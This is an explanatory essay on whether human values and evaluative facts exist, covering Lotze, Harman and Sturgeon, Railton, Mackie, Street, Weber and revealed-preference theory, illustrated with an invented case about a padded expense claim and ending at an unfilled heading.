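# Do human values exist, and can science study them?

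## What a human value is and what it would mean for one to exist

A human value, as most social scientists use the term, is something a person treats as important, such as honesty, family loyalty or freedom. People cite values to explain why someone resigned from a job or gave money away. Economists explain similar choices by citing preferences, psychologists score people's answers to questionnaires about values, and some neuroscientists look for brain activity that tracks how much a person wants an option. Scholars disagree about whether any of these terms refers to a real feature of a person, and about whether such a feature would cause behaviour or only help an observer predict it.

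In an invented case, Maya says that she values honesty and ranks it first on a questionnaire that lists a dozen values. A week later she claims expenses for a work trip and includes a £40 dinner she never ate. Nobody notices, but she feels ashamed for days. Which of these facts, if any, shows what she values?

What Maya says is some evidence that she values honesty, though people also say such things because they sound good. The questionnaire made her put one item above others that she may never have compared before. Her choice to make the false claim shows that £40 mattered more to her than accuracy that evening, but not that honesty didn't matter to her at all, since a person can consider two things important and still choose one over the other. Her shame looks like the best evidence that she holds herself to a standard of honesty, but she might feel much the same if she were only worried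 that a colleague would find out. To decide between these readings, one would have to know about situations that never happened, such as whether she would feel ashamed if discovery were impossible, or whether she would have taken the £40 from a friend.

The sociologists Martin and Lembo (2020) retell a real and much uglier case in *On the Other Side of Values*. Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who studied race in the United States in the 1940s, talked to Southern landowners who stressed how much honesty mattered to them. He thought they were sincere, but they also bragged to him about cheating Black people. Maya's shame is at least some evidence that she values honesty despite her padded claim, while the landowners had no such shame.

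Whether Maya has a lasting attitude towards honesty is a question about Maya, and the answer doesn't depend on whether honesty is good. Her valuing could be real even if nothing in the world is good, just as a fear of ghosts can be real even if ghosts don't exist. Whether honesty is good is a question about evaluative facts, which are facts about what is good, bad or worth wanting, as opposed to facts about what someone thinks good. Oliver (1998), in *Value, ontological status of*, raises further questions about evaluative facts, such as whether someone who calls a thing good ascribes a property to it and, if not, what they are doing.

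The question about Maya also has a modest and an ambitious version. The modest version is whether people value things, which hardly anyone denies. It requires only people, objects and acts of valuing. The ambitious version is whether Maya also has values, something beyond those separate acts that explains many of them. In the same way, Martin and Lembo distinguish saying that an apple has value from saying that one must appeal to values to explain what the apple picker does.

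### Lotze on what exists and what is valid

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, the concept of value began in eighteenth-century economics. German philosophers took it up in the nineteenth century because they needed a new basis for claims about how things ought to be. Thinkers in the tradition of Aristotle had assumed they could infer such claims from how things are, but the modern scientific outlook ruled that inference out.

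Hermann Lotze (1817–1881), who held degrees in both medicine and philosophy, made value central to his system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann Lotze*, he thought that science could explain what is but could never settle what it is worth. He used this argument against the race science of his day, writing that even if someone proved beyond doubt that the ancestors of Black people were apes, this would be no moral excuse for treating living people according to what their ancestors had been.

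Lotze's best-known distinction is between existence and validity. Stang, in *Platonism in Lotze and Frege*, shows that Lotze recognized four kinds of "actuality": things are, events occur, relations obtain, and propositions are valid. Lotze often shortened this to two, but he never allowed that validity might reduce to existence. For example, when Maya thinks that seven is prime, her thinking is an event that begins at some moment and stops when her attention wanders. The proposition that seven is prime has no beginning or end, would hold even if nobody had ever thought of it, and has no causal effect on anything. Lotze believed that Plato meant only this kind of validity when he wrote about the Forms, and that later readers wrongly turned them into a separate set of things.

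Values don't fit easily among either things that exist or truths that hold, such as theorems. On Martin and Lembo's reading, Lotze used values to join the two: a value is that which *ought to exist*. This is appealing because the claim that people ought to deal honestly seems to hold even in a town where everyone cheats, much as a theorem would. But the claim also concerns how people should act, which a theorem does not, and honest dealing can come to exist in someone's conduct.

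"Between" simplifies Lotze's scheme. His former student Merz (1906) described things, laws and values as three logically independent aspects of the world, which experience mixes together. Values are therefore a third region beside the other two. Lotze also did not treat the three as equals. Merz reports that as early as 1841, Lotze held that the idea of what ought to be is the key to what is.

Lotze held that a thing's value exists only in the mind that enjoys it, but denied that this made value merely subjective, and he left the difficulty unsettled. Vanmassenhove finds the same tension between the claim that feelings are necessary to generate values and the claim that the world of values stands apart from those feelings. Some later readers took Lotze's account towards feeling, and others towards forms of judgement that hold prior to any experience. In the example of the expense claim, Maya's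 shame is an event in her life, while the thought that she ought not to have cheated is supposed to be valid whatever she feels. The word "value" has been used for both ever since, and many arguments about whether values exist are partly about which one is meant.

### Values and their neighbours

From here on, a person's *value* is a lasting, general attitude of treating a kind of thing as important and believing that its importance is justified. Honesty is one of Maya's values if she treats it as important over many years, in matters ranging from expenses to friendships, and would stand by that attitude if challenged. The requirement of justification is old, and the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn included it in the definition that social scientists cite most.

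That requirement separates a value from a *desire*. Maya, for example, wants a cigarette at four o'clock but wishes she didn't. Wide agreement does not turn a desire into a value. Martin and Lembo remark that a liking for pizza is probably at least as widespread as approval of equal rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a *preference* as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another. This differs from wanting a single thing and from the impersonal claim that one thing is better. Maya can prefer a fine to a night in jail and want neither, and she can prefer the aisle seat without thinking that aisle seats matter. Some economists have defined preferences by choice alone, calling them revealed preferences.

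The meaning of *utility* has changed. For most nineteenth-century economists it was a quantity of pleasure, and people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the modern sense, utility is a set of numbers assigned to represent preferences a person already has. If Maya prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ordering, and so do 100, 50 and 2. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found ways to make the gaps between the numbers meaningful too. If Maya is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss that brings either tea or water, coffee's number must be halfway between the other two, which rules out 100, 50 and 2 but not 3, 2 and 1. Even then, the numbers don't measure pleasure. If her preferences run in a circle, with tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea, no numbers can represent them, because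 tea's number would have to be larger than itself.

A *norm* is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow. Maya's employer requires receipts, and she can comply for years without caring about them. In the study of learning, a *reward* is an outcome that makes a person or animal more likely to repeat what led to it. The £40 may act as a reward, making Maya more likely to file another false claim even if she disapproves of the first.

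*Interest* is the most ambiguous word in the group. Maya has an interest in her pension fund because she benefits from it, even though she never opens its letters. She also takes an interest in birds, though she gains nothing from them. Martin and Lembo argue that both kinds of interest are, at their core, a relation in which a person invests something of herself in an object. They say an interest is what remains when a value loses its claim to validity. In that sense, Maya could have an interest in honesty or birds without believing that anything justifies it.

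### Five tests of existence

Philosophers have no agreed test for whether Maya's value exists, but disputes about values depend mostly on five considerations, and it helps to keep them separate.

One test is independence from what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* describes realism about a subject as the claim that certain things exist, and that they exist and are as they are independently of anyone's beliefs, language or concepts. The moon is round whatever people say about it. A table is square in the same sense, although people built it, because that everyday kind of dependence is compatible with realism. Maya's valuing depends on her mind, just as anyone's belief that Cardiff is in Wales depends on that person's believing it. The test must allow this trivial dependence, or no mental state could ever pass. The useful question is whether Maya has the value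 regardless of what a psychologist, an employer or a theorist finds it convenient to suppose. Arguably, whether she has it should not depend on her own opinion either, since people make mistakes about themselves.

Another test is whether the value causes anything. Maya's valuing honesty passes if it contributed to her shame or has stopped her from making other false claims. Lotze's valid propositions fail this test by definition.

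A claimed cause must also be needed in the best explanation of the behaviour. It fails this test if other causes explain the behaviour fully. Suppose that fear of an audit, habit and a wish to be liked together explain everything Maya does about money. Saying that she also values honesty would then explain nothing more. A theory that defined her values as whatever leads her to act as she does would explain even less, because no behaviour could count against it.

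Response to intervention is harder to test in practice. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still doesn't prevent one. Similarly, a questionnaire score might predict Maya's conduct without measuring anything that causes it. To find out, someone would have to change how much she values honesty, keep her pay and the risk of discovery the same, and see whether her claims change. A failed attempt proves little by itself, and a clean test is difficult because most things that might change a value, such as a sermon or a scandal at work, also change what a person expects others to notice.

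The last test is data compression. Suppose there is a record of two hundred occasions on which Maya could have lied. If an observer can reconstruct most of it from the phrase "she is honest except about small sums owed by large firms", the phrase has captured a regularity. Some philosophers think that a regularity of this kind, which they call a real pattern, is enough for a value to exist. The test can go wrong when a description needs too many exceptions, as with Myrdal's landowners. They might be said to have valued honesty towards white people, but Martin and Lembo object that they might also have claimed that certain white people didn't deserve full honesty, and then made further exceptions. With enough exceptions, the description of the value becomes a list of the cases it was meant to summarise.

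These tests can give opposite answers about the same thing. Money depends on minds far more than a table does. Tables would still be there if everyone forgot what they were for, but a banknote that nobody would accept is only paper. Yet money has enormous effects. The anthropologist David Graeber, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, pointed out that pay represents the value of work that workers do in order to be paid. Money also responds to intervention, since people spend differently when their wages change. By contrast, people who believe in numbers think the number seven is independent of every mind but has never caused anything. The average taxpayer summarizes a large number of tax returns, but no such person exists.

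So a critic can show that values depend on minds without showing that they have no effects, and a psychologist can summarize people's answers neatly without having found a cause. It is fairly easy to show that Maya's valuing is independent in the relevant sense, and harder to show that it passes the tests of explanation and intervention. But much of the dispute about the goodness of honesty is over whether it is independent in that sense.

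### Four accounts

Realists about values hold that values exist and have their properties whether or not a theorist finds it useful to talk about them. On this view, a researcher can be wrong about what Maya values in the same way a doctor can be wrong about her blood pressure.

Constructivists hold that values exist but that something valuers do makes them what they are. In ethics, they claim that what follows from the standpoint of valuers determines which evaluative claims are true. Constructivists in psychology make a different claim, that people form many preferences while making the choice or answering the question that is supposed to reveal them.

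Fictionalists hold that talk of values is useful even though values do not literally exist. They would still say that Maya values honesty, much as an accountant talks about the average taxpayer.

Eliminativists hold that values do not exist and that the science in question should drop the concept. They would describe Maya in other terms, perhaps habits, desires and interests, and expect to lose nothing.

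Each of these is a position *about* something, and one can take it about evaluative facts, about people's valuings, or about both.

| Account | About evaluative facts | About valuings | About both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Honesty is good, whatever anyone thinks | Maya values honesty, whatever theorists find handy | Maya really values something that really is good |
| Constructivism | Honesty is good because this follows from the standpoint of valuers | Maya's ranking took shape as she filled in the form | Valuers' standpoints settle what is good, and being asked helps to form those standpoints |
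| Fictionalism | "Honesty is good" is literally untrue and worth saying | "Maya values honesty" is a handy summary with no such state behind it | Both sentences are useful and neither is literally true |
| Eliminativism | Inquiry should drop "good" | Psychology should drop "values" | Inquiry should drop both words |

Fictionalists have to explain why false statements are so useful. The philosopher Hartry Field tried to do this for arithmetic. He holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism explains, that "7 is prime" is false because there are no numbers. He thinks mathematics is still useful because it shortens reasoning about the physical world, and any conclusion it yields about that world already follows from premises that do not mention numbers. Anyone who says that "Maya values honesty" is a fiction needs a similar explanation of why the fiction helps to predict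 her behavior, if it does.

The table allows mixed positions. J. L. Mackie was an error theorist about morality: he held that simple moral judgements such as "Napoleon was evil" are all false, because nothing has the kind of property that they ascribe. He did not deny that people and their actions exist. Someone who agrees with him about goodness can still be a realist about Maya's valuing, and can study whether it lasts and whether it affects what she writes on an expense form. An error theory even requires that people make moral judgements, since otherwise nobody would be in error. One can also coherently be sure that honesty is good but doubt that anybody has a lasting, general attitude towards it. On that view, Maya's ranking, her padded claim and her shame are responses to three different situations, and no lasting attitude to honesty connects them.

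## Whether there are facts about what is good, and whether science could find them

Many people would say they can simply see that cruelty is wrong, at least in clear cases. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1977) asked whether seeing that something is wrong gives any evidence that it is. His argument concerns moral facts, evaluative facts about right and wrong, but philosophers have since used similar reasoning against evaluative facts of every kind.

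### Harman's burning cat

In Harman's example, someone turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it. She sees at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Harman calls this an observation because he uses the word for any belief that arises fairly directly from perception. Her moral views affect what she sees, but he accepts this because he thinks all observation depends on theory. She has to know something about childhood, animals and fire even to see that children are burning a cat.

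He also accepts that people test moral principles against such reactions. For example, the principle that it is always better to have five people alive and one dead than one alive and five dead seems right when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others. It seems wrong when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man who came in for routine tests and giving them his organs.

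Harman thinks ethics resembles science up to this point but differs in what explains the observer's thought. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." His training helps to explain the thought, but the thought is evidence of a proton only because the best explanation also includes a proton that caused the trail. To explain an observer's thought that burning the cat is wrong, we need the children, the petrol, the cat and the observer's moral outlook, but we don't seem to need the further fact that burning the cat is wrong.

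It is easy to miss this because "observation" can mean either what someone thinks or the event of her thinking it. A principle against causing needless suffering may explain why burning the cat is wrong. What it doesn't seem to explain is why she *thought* so. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Institutions*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Apart from claims about which judgements she makes, a person is justified in believing only what belongs to the best explanation of her making them.
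2. Moral claims do not belong to the best explanation of anyone's judgements.
3. So nobody is justified in believing any moral claim.

Harman considers two possible exceptions. The first is that the children might have burned the cat *because* it was wrong. But then their belief that it was wrong explains the act, and that belief could have been false. The second is mathematics. We have no causal contact with numbers, but physicists use arithmetic to explain what they observe, so their observations support arithmetic indirectly. Explaining observations doesn't seem to require purely moral assumptions in that way.

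Harman's alternative explanation for the observer's horror is her "moral sensibility", meaning the moral views she already holds, which produce her judgement. His case against moral evidence therefore relies on people having evaluative attitudes with real effects, though these need not be as lasting or general as values.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon thought Harman had been too quick to call moral facts irrelevant. According to a handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Sturgeon proposed testing whether an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact. It is irrelevant only if the fact would still have held had the assumption been false, and we could have explained it just as well.

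If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have had to be doing something different, such as washing the cat, because two acts can't differ in whether they are wrong unless they also differ in some other way. (Philosophers say that moral properties *supervene* on other properties.) The observer would then probably not have thought that they were doing wrong, so the wrongness passes the test. Sturgeon applied the same reasoning to history. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. He didn't think moral facts always pass the test. An observer who hates children and disapproves of whatever they enjoy would have disapproved of the washing too, so the wrongness doesn't explain her judgment.

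Harman may have had a different supposition in mind, in which the cat burns exactly as before but burning it isn't wrong. Sturgeon grants that the observer would still be horrified. But he argues that here too ethics does no worse than physics, because if physics were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still look at the trail and think "proton".

Harman answered in 1986 that passing the test isn't enough. Field (2010), a thesis on this dispute (not by Hartry Field), reports that Harman wanted a believable account of how an act's wrongness helps to produce someone's disapproval. Nobody believes that wrongness changes the light coming off the cat. Harman also pointed out that a moral epiphenomenalist, who thinks moral properties exist but have no effects, could agree with everything Sturgeon says about what would have happened otherwise.

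Sturgeon replied that this argument would apply equally to chemical, biological and psychological properties, which all depend on the properties of tiny particles. Few people conclude from this that pain has no effects, so he saw no reason to single out morality. As Field explains, the philosopher Alexander Miller thought that this reply missed the difficulty. Sturgeon had offered his test as *sufficient* to show that something helps to explain a judgement, but it isn't sufficient if an epiphenomenalist can accept its results.

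Field tries to repair Sturgeon's case with an idea from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A sealed glass container cracks when the water inside boils. Strictly speaking, particular molecules broke particular bonds in the glass, and the temperature is only a statistic about the molecules as a group. But "it cracked because the water was boiling" is a good explanation, since we learn from it that some molecule was bound to hit the glass hard enough to crack it. Perhaps we similarly learn from "she was horrified because it was wrong" that some cruelty or other was bound to horrify her.

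This explanation works only if people's disapproval follows wrongness fairly closely across many different acts. It can fail badly to do so, as it did with Myrdal's landowners, who boasted of cheating Black people. Also, a physicist can read a thermometer without knowing whether the glass will crack, but people usually find out whether an act is wrong by consulting moral judgements, which are what wrongness was supposed to explain. Sturgeon's defenders therefore need a way to identify wrong acts that doesn't rely on those judgements.

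Pust thinks Sturgeon attacked the wrong premise. He questions how anyone could justify the claim that people should believe only what helps to explain their judgements. One could reply that the claim seems obviously true, or that it fits our intuitions about which beliefs are justified, but the claim itself rules out using intuitions as evidence in that way. Thomas Nagel had made a related complaint. He argued that saying someone has a reason to do something is not offering the best explanation of anything, so it shouldn't be judged by that standard. These objections seriously weaken Harman's sceptical conclusion, but they give little help to anyone who hopes that science will find moral facts, because scientists mostly argue for unobserved things by showing what they explain.

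### Railton, Boyd and learning what is good for you

Harman himself described a way for science to reach evaluative facts. The average American never causes anything, but there are facts about the average American because we can define them through facts about actual Americans. Similarly, the goodness of a watch may just consist in facts such as its accuracy, which helps to explain why it keeps agreeing with the time announcements on the radio. Harman suggests that a thing is good to the extent that it serves the relevant interests, so a heavy waterproof watch is better for diving and a light one is better for a party. This account is harder to apply in Room 306, where the healthy man's interests conflict with those of the five patients, and nobody has said precisely how to weigh them.

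Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) starts with what is good for a single person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. If Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. In Railton's account, roughly, something is good for a person if his fully informed self would want him to want it. Facts about Lonnie's body determine what is good for him here, whether or not he knows them.

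These facts can also change what Lonnie does. He drinks milk and feels worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and feels better, so he goes back for more. He now wants something closer to what is good for him, although he still doesn't know that he was dehydrated. Railton thought that people often learn in this way, especially where results come quickly and they can try again. He described a similar process in societies. Norms that neglect a group's interests tend to cause discontent, which can eventually push the norms towards taking those interests into account. He identified what is morally right, roughly, with what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. His account adds an explanation that Sturgeon's example of slavery lacked, of how the injustice could lead to the movement against it without anyone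 having to perceive moral facts directly.

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) defended a similar view without such a formula. Boyd took goodness to be a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, autonomy and cooperative work. Biologists can study a species without listing features that every member must have, and Boyd thought people could investigate goodness in the same way. Field counts him among the Cornell realists, who hold that moral properties are natural but not reducible to any others. On this view, violence, theft and cruel mockery can all be wrong, just as creatures with very different nervous systems can all be in pain.

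Someone could still ask, "I agree that Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink the 7-Up, but *ought* he to?" Opponents of naturalism have often argued that if such a question makes sense, what ought to be done can't be the same thing as the natural fact. Harman points out that this argument is invalid as it stands, because a person who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O even though it is.

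A harder objection is that dehydration and ordinary learning already explain why Lonnie ends up drinking 7-Up, so a critic can accept every fact in the story without calling any of them evaluative. Railton conceded that his definitions might revise ordinary concepts somewhat. Harman warned that someone who goes too far in that direction, replacing the ordinary meaning of "ought" with a clearer one, may simply have given up on morality as people understand it. In *Moral explanation and moral objectivity*, Railton (1998) later wrote that disputes about moral explanation have many real issues at stake, not just one. Physiologists and psychologists have long been discovering facts about bodies and wants, and whether Railton and Boyd are right about goodness affects only whether those facts count as evaluative.

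### Mackie's error theory and Joyce's make-believe

J. L. Mackie held that simple moral judgements are all false. One of his two main arguments starts from disagreement. Moral codes differ greatly between societies, and Mackie thought that different ways of life explain this better than the idea that everyone perceives the same moral facts but most people perceive them badly. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the reverse. Biologists and historians disagree too, but he thought this was usually because their evidence is incomplete.

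A realist can reply that one principle may require different things in different places. For example, a rule about sharing water will be stricter in a desert, even if people everywhere care equally about fairness. Mackie answered that people mostly judge by reacting to the act itself, not by applying general principles. His argument depends partly on facts that anthropologists could supply, since it would be much stronger if disagreements persisted among people who agreed about all the circumstances. It does little to undermine Railton's account of a person's good, which allows different things to be good for different people.

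Mackie's other argument is that moral facts would be too strange to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that moral requirements are supposed to be both objective and categorical. An objective requirement doesn't depend on anybody's choices or preferences, and a categorical one gives a person a reason to follow it regardless of what she wants. If someone tells Maya that she will lose her job unless she stops arriving late, she can ignore the advice if she wants to lose her job. But wanting the £40 doesn't exempt her from the requirement not to cheat.

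In a passage quoted by Field, Mackie wrote that an objective good would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone acquainted with it would pursue it, whatever their desires. Nothing else we know of works like that, and we would need a special faculty to detect it, so Mackie concluded that there are no facts about what is objectively good.

Railton can agree that nothing has built-in to-be-pursuedness, because he doesn't think moral facts need it. On his view, a moral "ought" can apply to someone without giving her a reason that holds regardless of what she wants. A drawback is that a person who cares about nothing that morality protects may have no reason to be moral, and many people think morality is supposed to apply to her above all. Field also reports an objection from Crispin Wright. Mackie thought that the purpose of moral talk is to secure the benefits of cooperation,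 and "murder is bad" plainly serves that purpose better than "murder is good". Wright asks why we shouldn't then say that the moral claims that serve the purpose are true, instead of calling all moral claims false.

Richard Joyce agrees with Mackie that moral claims are false but thinks we have reason to keep making them, because they help us control ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* classes his view as revolutionary fictionalism because he recommends make-believe, whereas a hermeneutic fictionalist would say people already do something like this. Maya has practical reasons to be honest, such as keeping her reputation and staying on good terms with her colleagues. But on the evening when she fills in the form, she can easily persuade herself that none of these matters for £40. The thought "that would be wrong" stops this reasoning. Joyce thinks pretending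 could have the same effect as believing, since fiction arouses real emotions and a vivid image often moves people more than a calculation does.

Psychologists could test this. Maya can drop the pretence whenever she likes, so it may not work when she is most tempted to drop it. Joyce's fiction is that cheating is *wrong*. Even if it works, we would still need to ask whether talk of Maya's own values is also a useful fiction.

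### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Harman explained moral judgements by people's moral sensibility but didn't say much about where that sensibility comes from. Sharon Street took up this question in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), arguing that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, such as the survival of their children. Someone who believes in evaluative facts that are independent of all our attitudes has to say how selection relates to those facts.

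If natural selection shaped our values independently of any truths about what is good, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had led us to value the right things. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The alternative is that selection favored ancestors who grasped evaluative truths, because grasping them helped those ancestors have more surviving children. Street thinks this is worse biology. People disposed to care for their children left more descendants because of the care, and this explanation doesn't depend on whether the care was good.

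Street rejected the claim that value is independent of our attitudes, but she did not conclude that nothing is valuable. On her constructivist view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own evaluative attitudes together with the other facts. (This is separate from the psychologists' claim that preferences are constructed.) Maya can still be mistaken. If honesty matters more to her than £40, and she hasn't noticed that making the false claim conflicts with it, she has overlooked a reason not to make it. Evolution is no longer a threat on this view, because the attitudes it helped to shape now determine what is valuable for her.

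A drawback of Street's view is that people with horrible but consistent attitudes can have reason to act on them. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people above all else, could have most reason to do it. Her view also ties evaluative facts to psychology more closely than Mackie's does. If Maya has no settled attitudes, there may be very little for her reasons to follow from.

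Realists mainly reply by proposing a link between selection and goodness that doesn't require goodness to cause anything. In David Enoch's 2010 version, the link is that survival is usually at least somewhat good. Selection favours attitudes that help creatures survive, so it will have tended to make us favour things that are in fact good. The match between our attitudes and what is good is therefore not a coincidence.

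Street objects that Enoch's argument assumes one evaluative truth, that survival is good, while defending our ability to know any. Realists answer that we can't defend the reliability of eyesight either without trusting some of what we see. That seems fair, but the two cases aren't quite alike. We can discover visual errors by looking again, as when a stick that looks bent in water turns out to be straight. It is hard to see how we could use Enoch's reasoning to discover that selection had given us a false belief about the value of survival. Creatures that had evolved to prize something terrible could assume that it was good and defend their judgements in the same way.

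### What science can do either way

People can study valuing without first settling these disputes. John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people can test valuations by examining their conditions and consequences. People usually start to want something because something is lacking or has gone wrong, and the want involves a prediction that getting it will fix the problem, which can turn out to be wrong. Dewey used a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Their mistake is to value the pork without considering the houses they destroy to get it. If they considered that loss, they could then look for another way to cook pigs.

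Similarly, Maya expected to end up £40 better off and didn't foresee several days of shame. She might value the money differently next time, and an investigator could check whether she does. But Dewey's test always relies on something else that the person values. For example, the story is funny only because we assume that the villagers want their houses. Mackie could accept every result of such a test and still deny that the results show what is worth wanting, while Railton would say that the test often brings people closer to what is good for them.

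Max Weber, the German sociologist, drew the limit more strictly. *On the Role of Values in Social Research* (Hammersley, 2017) defends his principle of value-neutrality against the common complaint that no research is free of values. Weber never claimed that research was free of values, since researchers must at least care about truth. He meant that they should aim only at factual knowledge, try to stop their practical commitments from biasing it, and not present value conclusions as though their research had established them. A recommendation always requires a value premise as well as facts. Researchers may therefore say what follows if people accept certain values, as long as they state that condition clearly.

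Weber's other principle, value-relevance, is about what researchers choose to study and how they frame it. For example, they study poverty because it matters from various political points of view, but a value can guide the choice of question without determining the answer. Weber also thought that reason couldn't settle which ultimate values to put first. Hammersley thinks Weber was wrong about that, unless "reason" means strict logic from premises beyond all doubt, but he argues that value-neutrality doesn't depend on Weber's view. A realist can be sure that honesty is good and still agree that no survey has shown this.

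Definitions make this separation harder. What counts as poverty or well-being depends partly on value assumptions. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claim* for an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Higher incomes improve well-being" is an example. Researchers can test it with data, but only after deciding what well-being is, which involves a view about what makes a life go well.

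Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton tested this claim in 2010 with more than 450,000 responses to a survey of people in the United States. People's ratings of their lives on a scale from 0 to 10 kept rising with income, but their reported feelings from the day before stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Incomes above that level therefore seemed to go with greater well-being if well-being is a person's judgement of her life, but not if it is how she feels from day to day, and a larger survey could not have decided between these definitions.

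However, part of the disagreement turned out to be about measurement. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth collected reports of people's feelings through their phones and found that they kept improving at higher incomes. He then worked with Kahneman and Barbara Mellers to find out why the results differed, and in 2023 they reported that the levelling-off held only for the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth. The earlier questions had been poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness among everyone else. They worked this out without deciding what well-being is. The two definitions now give the same answer about higher incomes for most people, so the choice between them matters less, though they may still give different answers for the least happy.

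Alexandrova proposes that researchers keep making mixed claims but state the value judgements in their measures, check whether people disagree about them, and consult those affected if they do. Hammersley recommends exploring what follows from different definitions without promoting any as the right one. This is easy with income, because researchers can report both results. It is harder when a government wants a single figure to guide its spending, and Alexandrova's proposal is more useful in that case. But consultation shows what people *think* well-being is. Street might say that their views partly determine what well-being is for them, while a realist would say that they could all be wrong.

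A researcher can say "Maya values honesty" without making a mixed claim. The statement involves a judgement that honesty is important and justified, but Maya makes that judgement, not the researcher. A science of valuing can therefore study her attitude without taking a position on evaluative facts.

The study of values relies on an evaluative judgement when researchers start to correct what they find. Recording that Lonnie wants milk involves no judgement about whether milk is good. A researcher who says that Lonnie *really* values his health, and that the craving doesn't count, may only be reporting that he would give up the milk if he knew what it was doing to him. But he would also want different things if he were calmer, older, less homesick or more devout. To count some of these changes as improvements, and what he would want after them as what he truly values, a researcher needs a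 view about which ways of changing one's mind are better than others.

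## Whether preferences are patterns of choice or states of mind

A researcher who doesn't want to correct what people value could simply record what they choose. Economists have developed this approach since the 1930s, and some hold that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices. On that view, "Maya prefers coffee to tea" describes what she orders in cafés, and economists needn't assume that a state of mind causes her choices.

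### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to derive the theory of consumer demand from purchases alone. His colleagues derived it from preferences, which nobody could observe directly. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, quotes Samuelson's plan for "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Samuelson replaced preferences with a restriction on what people buy, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

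Suppose a buyer takes bundle *x* at prices *p*, and a different bundle *y* at prices *q*. Write *p·x* for the total cost of *x* at prices *p*. The axiom is then:

If *p·y* ≤ *p·x*, then *q·x* > *q·y*.

In words, if she took *x* when she could afford *y*, she takes *y* only when *x* costs more than she is spending.

For example, apples cost £1 a kilo on Monday and pears cost £2. A buyer spends £10 on 4 kilos of apples and 3 of pears, although 6 kilos of apples and 1 of pears would have cost her £8. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends £13 on 6 kilos of apples and 1 of pears, although Monday's basket would have cost £11. This breaks the axiom, and if more fruit is always better, no utility function can fit both purchases. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining £2 on extra fruit, so Monday's basket must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning,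 her purchase on Tuesday implies that Tuesday's basket has the higher utility.

Her behaviour isn't necessarily foolish, since she may have had guests on Monday who like pears. The axiom applies only if nothing relevant has changed except the prices and what she spends.

Samuelson's axiom didn't capture everything that utility theory implies about demand. Imagine someone who buys one kilo of fruit a day:

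| Day | Apples | Pears | Plums | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | £2 | £1 | £3 | Apples |
| Thursday | £3 | £2 | £1 | Pears |
| Friday | £1 | £3 | £2 | Plums |

A shopper might buy apples when she could afford pears, pears when she could afford plums, and plums when she could afford apples. No two of these purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference if she buys pears only when she can't afford apples, plums only when she can't afford pears, and apples only when she can't afford plums. But the three purchases together form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. He showed that a utility function can reproduce the demand of any buyer who satisfies it.

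Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to build such a function from a finite list of purchases. Suppose the first buyer had done the reverse, taking 6 kilos of apples and 1 of pears on Monday for £8, and 4 and 3 on Tuesday for £11. Each basket was too expensive on the day she took the other, so these purchases are consistent. Where *a* is kilos of apples and *b* is kilos of pears, one function of Afriat's kind is:

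*u*(*a*, *b*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 8 and 2*a* + *b* − 11

Both baskets score 0, and nothing else she could have bought with the same money on either day scores more. If both fruits later cost £1 a kilo and she has £7 to spend, the highest-scoring basket she can buy is 5 kilos of apples and 2 of pears, so an economist who uses the function will predict that she buys it. But changing the 11 to a 10 gives another function that fits her two purchases equally well, and an economist who uses that one will predict 4½ kilos of apples and 2½ of pears.

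An economist who fits such a function claims that the purchases are consistent. If he uses it to predict, he also claims that she will keep choosing the same way. He doesn't claim that she calculates anything or that the score of 0 measures something inside her. The dispute is over whether the function also describes something that led her to buy the fruit.

### Three meanings of revealed preference

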